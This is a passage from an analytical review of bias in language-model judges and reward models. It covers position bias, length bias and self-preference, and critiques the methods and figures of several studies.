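The measured gap can never exceed half the consistency. A judge that always reverses has a gap of zero by definition, even if one model's answers are far better than the other's. A gap of 0.4 requires a consistency of at least 0.8, and the maximum gap of 0.5 requires perfect consistency. The bound holds when ties are allowed, because ties and half ties also count as half a win. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which benchmark allowed ties, but this doesn't affect the bound.

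In an extreme example from the appendix, Llama 4 Scout had an average consistency of 0.12 on DevBench, so its measured gaps can't average more than 0.06. Llama 3.3 70B judged the same answers with a consistency of 0.89, which allows an average gap of up to 0.445. The same models could therefore appear nearly equal under one judge and far apart under the other. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. At most 2% of its swap tests can therefore have a consistent winner, which limits the measured gap to 0.01.

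Chance alone can produce the reported pattern. Suppose a judge reverses on a random 30% of questions and otherwise always picks the better model. If it happens to reverse once in a set of ten questions, its consistency is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45. If it reverses five times, its consistency is 0.5 and the gap is 0.25. Across many such sets, consistency would rise with the gap in a straight line, even though quality had no influence on the reversals. The real study also used sets of only eight or ten questions, so luck must have moved many of its points in this way.

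The win rate could instead be computed from consistent winners only, leaving out the reversals. Shi and colleagues rejected this method because it ignores the pairs where similar quality may have caused the reversal. It can also overstate the quality gap. If a judge reverses nine times out of ten, only one consistent winner remains, so one model gets a win rate of 100% and the measured gap between the two models is the largest possible.

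The inequality sets a minimum for consistency but no maximum. If each model consistently won five questions out of ten, the gap would be zero and the consistency perfect. Low consistency near a 50% win rate is therefore a real observation, but similar answers may cause reversals, reversals may make models look similar, or both. Quality probably has some effect, since the candidates ranged from weak early chatbots to GPT-4, but the study can't establish how large it is. Its evidence that judges differ, that tasks differ and that order matters more than noise doesn't use the gap, so this problem doesn't affect it.

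The same data could support a better test, which would compare one judge's reversals with the verdicts of the other 14. The judge's own verdicts would then not be used to measure the quality gap, although the test would not correct for errors the judges have in common. At least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, and fewer than 2% of pairs divided them badly. Shi and colleagues expect position bias to be most common on the divisive pairs.

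### Using the judge's scores instead

An earlier study used scores to measure how close two answers were in quality. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to compare Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions with those of two other models, ChatGPT and the weaker Alpaca-13B. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply, and the answer with the higher score won. The researchers called it a conflict when swapping the order of the answers changed the result.

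| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflicts | Estimated $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | −2.6 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% | −1.4 |

Both judges had fewer conflicts when the opponent was Alpaca. Wang and colleagues suggested that the bias was still there but too weak to overturn a large difference in quality, which is the constant-bias hypothesis. As a test of this hypothesis, the last column lists the slot bonus $b$ estimated from the win rates with the log-odds formula (a positive value favors the first slot). For both judges, the estimate is larger against the opponent closer in quality, which fits a bias that grows as the quality gap narrows.

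This is weak evidence, though. With 80 questions, the margin of error on GPT-4's estimate for Alpaca is about ±0.6, so its two values may not differ. The difference for ChatGPT is harder to attribute to chance. But the win rates combine questions where the answers were close in quality with questions where they were far apart, and combining them can shrink an estimate of $b$.

The researchers also grouped GPT-4's comparisons by score difference. Order affected the results strongly when the scores differed by one point or less, but the results were relatively stable at differences of three points or more. This measure isn't independent either, since GPT-4 assigned the scores and they also determine its verdict. A smaller shift in scores is enough to reverse a one-point gap than a three-point gap. The finding does show that GPT-4's scores rarely shifted enough to reverse the larger gaps when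 the answers changed places, but it is little evidence of whether the bias itself grows as the gap narrows.

Three of the researchers had labeled every Vicuna-ChatGPT comparison as a win, a tie or a loss. They used these labels to check GPT-4's accuracy, but not to measure how close the two answers were in quality. When they replaced the 20% of GPT-4's verdicts that varied most across repeated calls in both orders with the human majority label, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. This gain means that about 56% of the replaced verdicts had been wrong, compared with about 33% of the rest, so the unstable verdicts were also less accurate.

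### Fifty runs on close pairs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions and, in separate calls, score each answer 50 times. The repetition makes the average scores fairly precise. The scores still come from the judge, but not from the same reply as the verdict.

Instability varied widely between questions. The median question had a flip rate (the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict) of only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but eight questions per judge exceeded 20%. Many questions with almost equal average scores had high flip rates. The paper also reports flip rates of 23.6% on hard questions and 2.9% on easy ones, but it defines a hard question as one with a flip rate of at least 10%, so this contrast is circular too.

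The study can't show how position bias changes with the quality gap. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there were few pairs with a clear winner for comparison. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so flips could come from noise or position bias. At temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness, flip rates fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in the service, but if the order still varied in those runs, position bias could explain some of them too. One question still had a flip rate of 50%, the rate expected from a judge that always chose the answer in the same position.

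Most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts favored "A" on 72% of questions, but this result is also hard to interpret because the meaning of "A" is unclear. It is the answer in the first slot in the results section, but "Response A" in the methods section is the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, which the judge may favor because it is its own, according to the limitations section. If A always means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the 72% doesn't measure a preference for the first slot. Because the study used only 29 questions and two judges from one company, it is best read as evidence that instability clusters in certain questions.

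### Making the choice harder

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, controlled the difficulty by creating three conditions from 7,609 questions in an Italian reading-comprehension test. In the easiest, the model saw a passage containing the answer and chose between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The second condition removed the passage. The third replaced both options with answers unrelated to the question, so there was no good reason to prefer either.

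They added two sets of pairs with human labels. One came from WebGPT, a dataset of long answers that people had rated in pairs, and included only pairs with unequal ratings. The other contained 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and a similar one had not. The models saw the two replies without the original post.

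The paper reports each model's accuracy when the preferred answer comes first and when it comes second. The estimates of $b$ in the table come from these figures, after excluding invalid replies, which the paper appears to count as wrong.

| Model | Passage | No passage | Irrelevant answers | WebGPT | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
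| Gemini 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

Across the three versions of the Italian test, every model's estimate is furthest from zero when both answers are irrelevant, and closest or nearly closest to zero when the passage is present. Labruna and colleagues conclude that position bias is "conditional—not fixed" and grows exponentially with uncertainty. The test can't show exponential growth because it has only three conditions and no numerical scale of uncertainty, but the claim that the bias is conditional deserves a closer look.

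Pooling could explain much of the increase. Suppose a model has a constant bonus of 0.85, roughly Gemini 1.5's estimate for irrelevant answers. Suppose also that 92% of the questions with a passage are easy, with $d = 5$, and the other 8% mislead the model just as strongly, with $d = -5$. Its accuracy would be 91.9% with the correct answer first and 90.6% with it second. From these figures, the formula gives $b = 0.08$, less than a tenth of the true value. The small estimates in the first column are therefore compatible with a constant bias.

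Pooling can't explain a change of direction, however. A constant preference for the first slot would help whichever answer was there on every question, easy or hard. But under the same instructions, Phi-4 favored the second slot when it had to choose without a passage and the first when both answers were irrelevant. All five models favored the second slot on the Reddit pairs, but four of them favored the first on WebGPT. The researchers suggest that the models learned from online debates that the stronger argument tends to come second.

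These shifts rule out a fixed slot bonus for each model across all kinds of text, but they don't show that the bias grows as answers get closer in quality. The conditions also differ in subject, length and type of answer, and pairs of irrelevant answers are an unusual kind of tie. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2 gave invalid replies to more than a fifth of the questions with irrelevant answers. WebGPT's human ratings allowed a cleaner test because they run from −1 to 1 and show how strongly people preferred an answer, but the study reports a single result for all the unequal pairs.

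### Newer judges and outside standards

Position effects persist in more recent work. In *PRIMEAPE*, published in November 2026, judges kept their verdict after the answers swapped positions in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. Their preference for the first slot was strongest for relevance (+0.20) and weakest for naturalness (+0.06), though the benchmark's creators consider naturalness one of the most subjective criteria. That doesn't fit well with the idea that bias is always largest where the standard is vaguest. But these are averages over judges, so opposite preferences may have canceled out.

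Noise now varies widely between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts on a rerun, compared with 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku's stability does not rule out position bias. In *BayesJudge*, which used different tasks, nearly all of the same model's reversals favored the second slot.

A few studies use a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* added a clause to the prompt that nudged Google's Gemma toward the first slot. The clause raised Gemma's position effect by 0.193 on items from JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, but by less than 0.01 on items from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. A constant bonus for the first slot would produce this difference if Gemma was closer to undecided on the JudgeBench pairs. Only 24 of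 the items came from JudgeBench, but an earlier run with 60 gave almost the same result (0.189).

Reversals are also common on pairs that aren't ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges on RewardBench, where people had verified that one answer in each pair was better. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 56.7% when they combined its verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1% when they averaged its probabilities over both orders before picking a verdict. Many of the conflicting verdicts thus contained usable information about which answer was better, so a reversal by a weak judge is poor evidence that two answers are equal. Averaging the probabilities raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

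The same researchers compared disagreement among people with the spread of the judge's probabilities on 961 MT-Bench pairs. The rank correlation was only 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, depending on the format, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no correlation when it had to say which answer was better. Pairs that divide people may not be the ones that leave a judge undecided. But each pair had only about 2.6 human votes, too few to measure disagreement well, so the true correlation could be considerably stronger. In Zarei and colleagues' study of news summaries, reversed pairs were barely more similar than consistent ones, so similarity between the texts doesn't predict reversals well either.

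### Constant or growing bias

Observed reversals show that position affects verdicts well beyond random noise, and that it changes more of them when the choice is difficult. Both hypotheses predict the second pattern. The estimates of $b$ from the 2023 and Italian studies suggest a growing bias, but pooling could have produced much of that trend. The Gemma results fit a constant bias and a growing one equally well. Overall, this evidence doesn't favor either hypothesis.

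The Italian results confirm that a judge's position bias varies with the material. GPT-4's evenly split reversals suggest that the favored position can change even within one benchmark, so researchers would have to estimate the bias again for each new task.

Existing judgments may be enough for a decisive test of whether order effects vary with the quality gap. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks with human preferences, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Their model estimates a single order effect for each judge on each dataset, but researchers could group the pairs by how strongly people preferred one answer and estimate the effect for each group. The groups would need a similar mix of tasks, and each pair would need enough human votes to separate near ties from clear wins.

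## Pairs that differ only in length or not at all

Researchers can avoid measuring the quality gap by building pairs that have none. They copy an answer, change one feature of the copy that shouldn't affect its quality, and have the judge compare the two versions. One choice may be noise, but a judge that keeps choosing the version with the feature across many pairs is biased toward it. Researchers need this kind of experiment to test for length bias because a swap test can't separate length from quality. In the news data of Zarei and colleagues, for example, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs before they controlled for length, but a longer summary may also cover more of the article.

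The experiment depends on the change leaving quality alone. The only way to be certain of that is to change nothing.

### Identical answers

The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 always called a tie between an answer and an exact copy of it, but not every newer model does. In *The Format is the Filter*, published in October 2026, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts and compared each with the reference answer for its prompt. The reference answers were among the 15,406, so 4,000 of the comparisons were between an answer and itself.

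Each judge also compared 500 answers with the reference in both orders. The verdicts run from +2 to −2, and the formulas given earlier split them into a preference $q$ between the answers and a slot bias $b$, which is positive when the judge favors the first slot.

| Judge | Ties on identical answers | Slot bias $b$ in the two-order test | Correlation of $q$ with GPT-4's quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
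| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.8% | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 42.3% | +0.89 | 0.10 |

DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always declared a tie between identical answers, but both favored the second slot in the two-order test. DeepSeek picked a winner in at most 4.2% of its comparisons of identical answers, so its average position bias there was at most 0.084, about a quarter of its bias in the two-order test. The bias was weaker presumably because the model detects that the answers are identical.

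Nemotron's average verdict on identical answers was +0.92, almost the same as its bias in the two-order test. This is consistent with a constant bias but is only weak evidence for one, because Nemotron's preferences barely followed GPT-4's scores and it may have treated most pairs as near ties.

DeepSeek's position bias did not show up in its self-comparisons, but it was large enough to affect which answers DeepSeek selected. In another part of the study, the judges compared every pair of answers to a prompt once, always with the earlier-listed answer in the first slot. DeepSeek chose the last of four listed answers 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron chose the first 67.5% of the time. The listing order was almost unrelated to quality, so both figures would be about 25% without a position effect.

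*Judging the Judges*, Soumik's 2026 comparison of bias remedies, shows that a good result on identical answers can mislead. On 50 identical pairs, the shares of verdicts for the two slots differed by at most 0.04 for each of five judges, and Soumik called position bias negligible. But on 400 ordinary MT-Bench pairs, judging in both orders and counting any disagreement as a tie raised GPT-4o's tie rate from 4% to 21% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 4% to 17%. Noise may account for some of these disagreements, though the judges ran at a low temperature.

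In a less artificial test from the 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice. Two samples from one model are equally good on average, so a lopsided split between the first and second positions is a sign of bias. When shown each pair in both orders, GPT-4 favored whichever answer came first on 30% of pairs and whichever came second on 5%. Anthropic's Claude-v1 favored the first on 75% and never the second. The judges that always tied on exact copies therefore showed position bias once the wording differed. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favored the first answer on 11% of pairs and the second on 29%, so part of its original preference had been for the label "Assistant A".

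### Padding and truncation

The first well-known length test was also part of the MT-Bench paper. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the new version before the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that covered everything twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two. An answer that repeats itself is probably worse than the original, so the test measures both whether a judge prefers longer answers and whether it detects an obvious defect.

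Soumik used a subtler form of padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on math, coding, creative writing, factual topics and instruction following, then elaborated on each answer without adding new facts. The expanded versions were 2.8 times as long on average. The padding score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It ranges from −1 to +1, and ties count as zero.

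In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers at sentence boundaries to about 40% of their length. The full version is more complete, so a judge is correct to prefer it.

| Judge | Padding score, basic prompt | Padding score, detailed prompt in both orders | Accuracy on truncated pairs, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
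| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

Neither the truncated pairs nor the padded pairs are enough alone. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the truncated pairs, just like a judge that detects missing content, but the padded pairs distinguish the two. A padding score near zero could also come from a judge that ignores both length and content, but that judge would do no better than chance on the truncated pairs. GPT-4o's scores of −0.04 on padding and 96% on truncation together suggest that it detects missing content and doesn't reward length for its own sake, at least under the basic prompt.

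Llama's 88% also shows that it doesn't just count words, since a judge that did would have made no mistakes on the truncated pairs. Truncation is an easy test, though, because most people would notice that more than half of an answer is missing.

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on the padding scores can be as large as ±0.28, so the basic-prompt scores for GPT-4o and Claude are indistinguishable from zero. In 16 pairs, the "expanded" version also came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer. As a result, the longer answer was in the first slot in 34 pairs and in the second in 16. A judge that always chose the first slot, regardless of length, would get a padding score of +0.36.

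The detailed prompt helps rule out answer position as the explanation. It had the judge reason step by step and score five criteria. Each pair was judged in both orders, and any disagreement between the two counted as a tie. A judge that chose by position would therefore produce ties, but Llama and the two Gemini models still clearly favored the longer answers.

The detailed prompt also shifted GPT-4o's and Claude's preferences toward longer answers, although it raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. Two of the prompt's five criteria are completeness and reasoning depth, and padding can look like either.

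These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less susceptible. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias on MT-Bench and found values below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, though it warns against generalizing beyond its single rubric and its way of measuring length differences. Its numbers are on a different scale from Soumik's. MT-Bench also contains many pairs with a clear winner, so a length preference that decides only close pairs would have little effect on the average across all pairs.

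### Whether padding leaves quality unchanged

Someone could lengthen the showerhead answer by repeating the soaking step or by explaining why vinegar dissolves limescale. Both could count as elaboration, but the repetition wastes the reader's time, while the explanation might be worth having even though it adds no instruction.

Soumik scores a tie as the right verdict on every padded pair, but this conflicts with crediting Claude with sensitivity to quality for leaning toward the shorter answers. If padding makes an answer worse, the ideal score is −1, and GPT-4o's −0.04 would mean it failed to choose the better answer on at least about half the pairs. Part of Llama's +0.44 is deserved if the elaboration helps readers.

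Comparing judges with people avoids this problem. Soumik did this for formatting, using pairs with the same content in Markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose. Two annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The difference between those rates is better evidence of bias than the judges' rates alone. The same comparison on padded answers would show how far people share a judge's preference for length.

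The most careful check is a machine translation study, *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), of automatic metrics that score a translation without a correct one for comparison. The researchers had a language model write five versions of each translation, then used a separate metric to select 1,851 pairs that were close in quality but not nearly identical. Two professional translators per language pair assessed both versions without knowing which one the researchers had labeled as shorter. The researchers kept only the 1,759 pairs that both translators considered equal.

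On these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the longer translation about 59% of the time when translating from English and 58% when translating into English, with equal scores counted as half. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were within about two points of 50%. Several metrics trained specifically on translation ratings tended to favor the shorter version. Length bias can therefore favor either longer or shorter translations, even when experts confirm that the pair is equal. But the translators judged quality by the errors they found, so a wordy but accurate translation could count as equal and still be less pleasant to read.

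### Pairs that people rated as ties

Researchers can collect pairs that people have already called ties instead of constructing equal pairs. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this with models that judge spoken answers. They converted Chatbot Arena conversations into speech, kept the original human votes, and examined the tied pairs in which one answer was at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) longer. Every model they tested favored the longer answer by more than chance could explain.

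Despite this bias, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the chatbots correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues give two reasons. The bias mainly affects pairs close in quality, and tied pairs make up only about 20% of their data. The bias also doesn't favor particular chatbots, so the extra wins are spread among them.

Arithmetic supports the argument about the number of ties. Suppose 20% of pairs are ties and the judge gives the longer answer 70% of them instead of half. A chatbot that always wrote the longer answer would then raise its overall win rate by only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, or four percentage points. That could reorder two close competitors, but it would rarely move a weak chatbot past a strong one. The gain would be much larger on a leaderboard where most pairs are ties. The second reason would not hold for a developer that trained its model to write longer answers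 than everyone else's.

The claim that the bias mainly affects close pairs is plausible, but the length test can't confirm it because it covers only tied pairs. Human ties are also an imperfect standard, because when a voter calls two good answers tied, the longer one may still contain slightly more useful information. A judge that prefers it for that reason would appear biased. The prompt also told the models to use ties "sparingly", which pushed them to pick a winner.

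For position bias, the same researchers did vary the quality gap, which they measured with human ratings. GPT-4o-Audio compared clips of synthetic English speech that listeners had rated for naturalness from 1 to 5. Its verdicts changed with the order more often as the difference in ratings shrank. Using human ratings avoids the circular measures of some earlier studies, but the result doesn't settle whether the bias itself grows, because a constant bonus for one position or random noise would produce the same trend. All the pairs also differed by more than one point, so none were near ties.

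### Length bias in reward models

Developers train language models with reward models, which are similar to automated judges. A reward model scores one answer at a time, and the model in training learns to write answers that score well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem they collected a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a version of the correct solution that a language model had lengthened to about 477 words.

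They compared each correct version with the incorrect solution rather than with the other correct version. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often in both cases. A reader may reasonably find the long solution tedious, but that shouldn't make it lose to a wrong answer, so the test doesn't depend on whether padding is neutral. If the rewriting introduced mistakes, though, some of the penalty for the long version would be fair.

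The oldest model, based on Microsoft's DeBERTa, performed at chance when the solutions were similar in length but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. It evidently couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and favored the longer one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

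The researchers reduced both biases by editing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for the long correct solutions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and treated the result as a "length direction". Removing the part of each activation that lies along this direction narrowed the accuracy gaps. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

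A reward model scores each answer without seeing the other, so padding an answer changes its score by the same amount whatever the other answer is. Length would still decide a larger share of close comparisons than of others, as any constant bias does. A judge that reads both answers could give a length bonus that depends on the gap in quality between them.

### Length bias at several quality gaps

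These studies show that pairwise judges favor longer answers when two answers are equally good. None of them reports how this bias changes with the quality gap between the answers, so they don't show that it is strongest when the answers are equal. Zhao and colleagues built pairs with different quality gaps, but they varied citation-like formatting rather than length.

The missing experiment would take pairs with a known quality gap and pad the worse answer. Let $d$ be the gap and $c$ the bonus for the padding, both in log-odds. Padding raises the worse answer's chance of winning from $\sigma(-d)$ to $\sigma(c-d)$. If the bonus is 1 at every gap, the results should look like this.

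| Quality gap $d$ | Worse answer wins, unpadded | Worse answer wins, padded | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 7 |

The padding has as much effect at a gap of 1 as on equal answers. A bonus that faded as the gap widened would produce a much faster decline. Researchers could distinguish a constant bonus from a fading one by converting each pair of win rates to log-odds and subtracting, which gives $c$.

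Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected most of the data needed for the missing experiment in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They planted errors in 2,092 answers, had GPT-4o rate how subtle each error was, and padded a copy of each flawed answer to about twice its length. A judge passed their length test on a pair if it chose the correct answer both with and without the padding. On 245 pairs that had fooled at least one judge, the best of seven judges had a pass rate 74 points higher than the worst. But a judge that misses the error even without padding also fails, so a low pass rate isn't necessarily due to length. Grouping the pairs by subtlety and comparing accuracy before and after padding would come close to the missing experiment. However, subtlety is only a rough proxy for the quality gap, because a subtle error can be serious.

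In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used pairs of correct and complete answers in which one answer was less clear. They padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. Both tests are needed because a bias toward padding lowers a judge's accuracy only when the worse answer is padded, and a bias against padding only when the better answer is. They tested ordinary judges and typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Across most of their bias tests, not only those for length, the changes mainly flipped verdicts in which the decision model had low confidence.

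Flips are concentrated among unsure verdicts, as they would be if the bonus were constant, so this pattern doesn't favor a growing bonus. Lukassen and colleagues recorded the probabilities before and after each change, which could allow a sharper test. If padding moves the log-odds equally far for sure and unsure verdicts, the bonus is constant. The comparison would at least distinguish a large bias from an easily overturned verdict, although a model's confidence isn't an outside measure of the quality gap.

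The translation study did vary quality directly. Zhang and colleagues joined up to five consecutive passages of error-free translation and found that all six metrics gave lower scores as the text grew. They then planted an error in the first passage and repeated the test with two of the metrics. For MetricX-24, which was trained on human ratings, a minor error hardly altered the effect of length, while a major error weakened it. The other metric, a version of Gemini trained to find translation errors, showed no consistent pattern. Although these metrics scored one translation at a time and the added text was new content rather than padding, the MetricX-24 result suggests that a length effect measured on good answers may differ in size on bad ones.

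## Self-preference when the judge's own answer is no better

A judge that writes good answers should often pick its own, so how often it does so is a poor measure of self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of rival answers. Much of that was deserved, since the eight judges together ranked its answers first 69.3% of the time. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answer above only 30.2% of rival answers, but it still ranked its answers 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

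A judge with a self-win rate above 50% can even be slightly biased against its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while three reference models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time.

To interpret a self-win rate, researchers need to know how often an unbiased judge would have picked the same answer. They have estimated this in several ways, and their results conflict partly because the methods measure different things.

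### Twenty judges on near ties

Yang and colleagues removed most of the quality difference by keeping only near ties, which they identified with the 0.25-point rule and the two scoring models described earlier. Twenty other models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and served as judges. Each judge compared its own answer with every near-tied answer to the same question, which gave it 1,004 to 1,396 pairs. It saw each pair in both orders and could reply only "A" or "B".

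Let $\rho$ be the share of these pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. For the baseline, the judge compares two answers by other models that are near ties with its own answer and with each other. The researchers designate one of the two as the target, and $\rho_0$ is the share of baseline pairs in which the target wins in both orders. The self-preference score is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_0.$$

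The table shows seven of the 20 judges. Its last column comes from a separate test on 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | Own answer wins twice ($\rho$) | Target wins twice ($\rho_0$) | Self-preference ($\beta$) | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 | 85% |
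| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −0.102 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest. Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three scored near zero. The 20 scores average only about +0.02 because large biases in opposite directions nearly cancel out.

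Yang and colleagues required 80% accuracy on clear pairs, and seven judges fell short. Of the other 13, six have positive scores, five have negative scores and two have scores near zero, so weak judges don't explain the split.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't cancel general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, if each answer in a baseline pair is equally likely to be the target. This contradicts Yang and colleagues, who argue that the subtraction does cancel them. A judge that always picks the longer answer, whoever wrote it, picks the target in half of the baseline pairs, so $\rho_0 = 0.5$. If the judge also writes the longest answers, then $\rho = 1$ and $\beta = +0.5$. If it writes the shortest, $\beta = -0.5$.

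The score therefore shows whether a judge favors its own answers more than their ratings warrant, but not why. Claude's negative score might mean that Claude marks answers down because they are its own, or only that it favors a style it doesn't usually write in.

### Steady choices between answers rated equal

The baseline also shows how often a judge picks a consistent winner between two near-tied answers that it didn't write. Let $C$ be the share of baseline pairs with a consistent winner. If each answer serves equally often as the target, the winner is the target half the time. Then $\rho_0 = C/2$, so

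$$C = 2\rho_0.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the same answer in both orders on about 84% of pairs, LongCat on about 87% and Llama-3.2-3B on about 1%. A judge choosing at random would do so on 50%. Llama must have chosen by position on almost every pair, which a swap test reveals. The two scoring models had rated the answers in each pair as nearly equal, yet under forced choice a swap test would count all of Claude's consistent verdicts as sound.

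The published counts don't fully support the assumption behind the doubling. The paper's formula uses every baseline pair twice, with each answer as the target once, so the totals should be even, but Claude's is 773. By the same formula, Claude's 1,155 near ties should have produced at least 5,000 baseline pairs, so the researchers presumably used a sample. If they chose the targets at random, the 84% is accurate to within about seven points. LongCat picked its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of its near ties, so at least that share had a consistent winner, whether or not the assumption holds.

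A consistent choice may still be reasonable. A judge that prioritizes avoiding damage to a nickel finish will pick the Claude showerhead answer every time, while the scoring models may give that warning less weight. But the figures show that a consistent verdict under forced choice is poor evidence of a clear quality gap.

Consistency also limits how large the self-preference score can be. If a judge is equally consistent on its own pairs and on baseline pairs, $\beta$ must lie between $-C/2$ and $+C/2$. Llama's score could not have been further from zero than 0.007, so its near-zero result is not evidence of fairness. Kimi K2 Thinking scored −0.102, close to its lower limit of −0.108. When it picked a consistent winner, it almost never picked itself. But it was right on only 51% of clear pairs, which is surprising for a strong reasoning model. Having to answer with a single letter may have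 disrupted its judging.

### How equal the pairs are

These findings all depend on the scores that define a near tie, which are imprecise. The two scoring models gave scores within 0.25 points of each other on only 48.4% of answers, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.66. However, the threshold rule matched the human experts' grouping on about 80% of hard pairs.

A rough calculation suggests that mislabeled pairs can't explain the extreme scores. Suppose that in a fifth of LongCat's near ties its own answer was actually better, and that it picked that answer in both orders. If it chose its own answer at the baseline rate in the remaining pairs, $\rho$ would be $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.434 = 0.547$, for a score of +0.11, compared with the observed +0.307. The opposite assumption for Claude, that its own answer was worse in every mislabeled pair, gives −0.08, compared with the observed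 −0.229.

Mislabeled pairs could distort the results more if they made up much more than a fifth of the total and consistently favored the same author. Such a consistent tilt could arise if both scoring models rated LongCat's style too low and Claude's too high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured bias relative to these two models.

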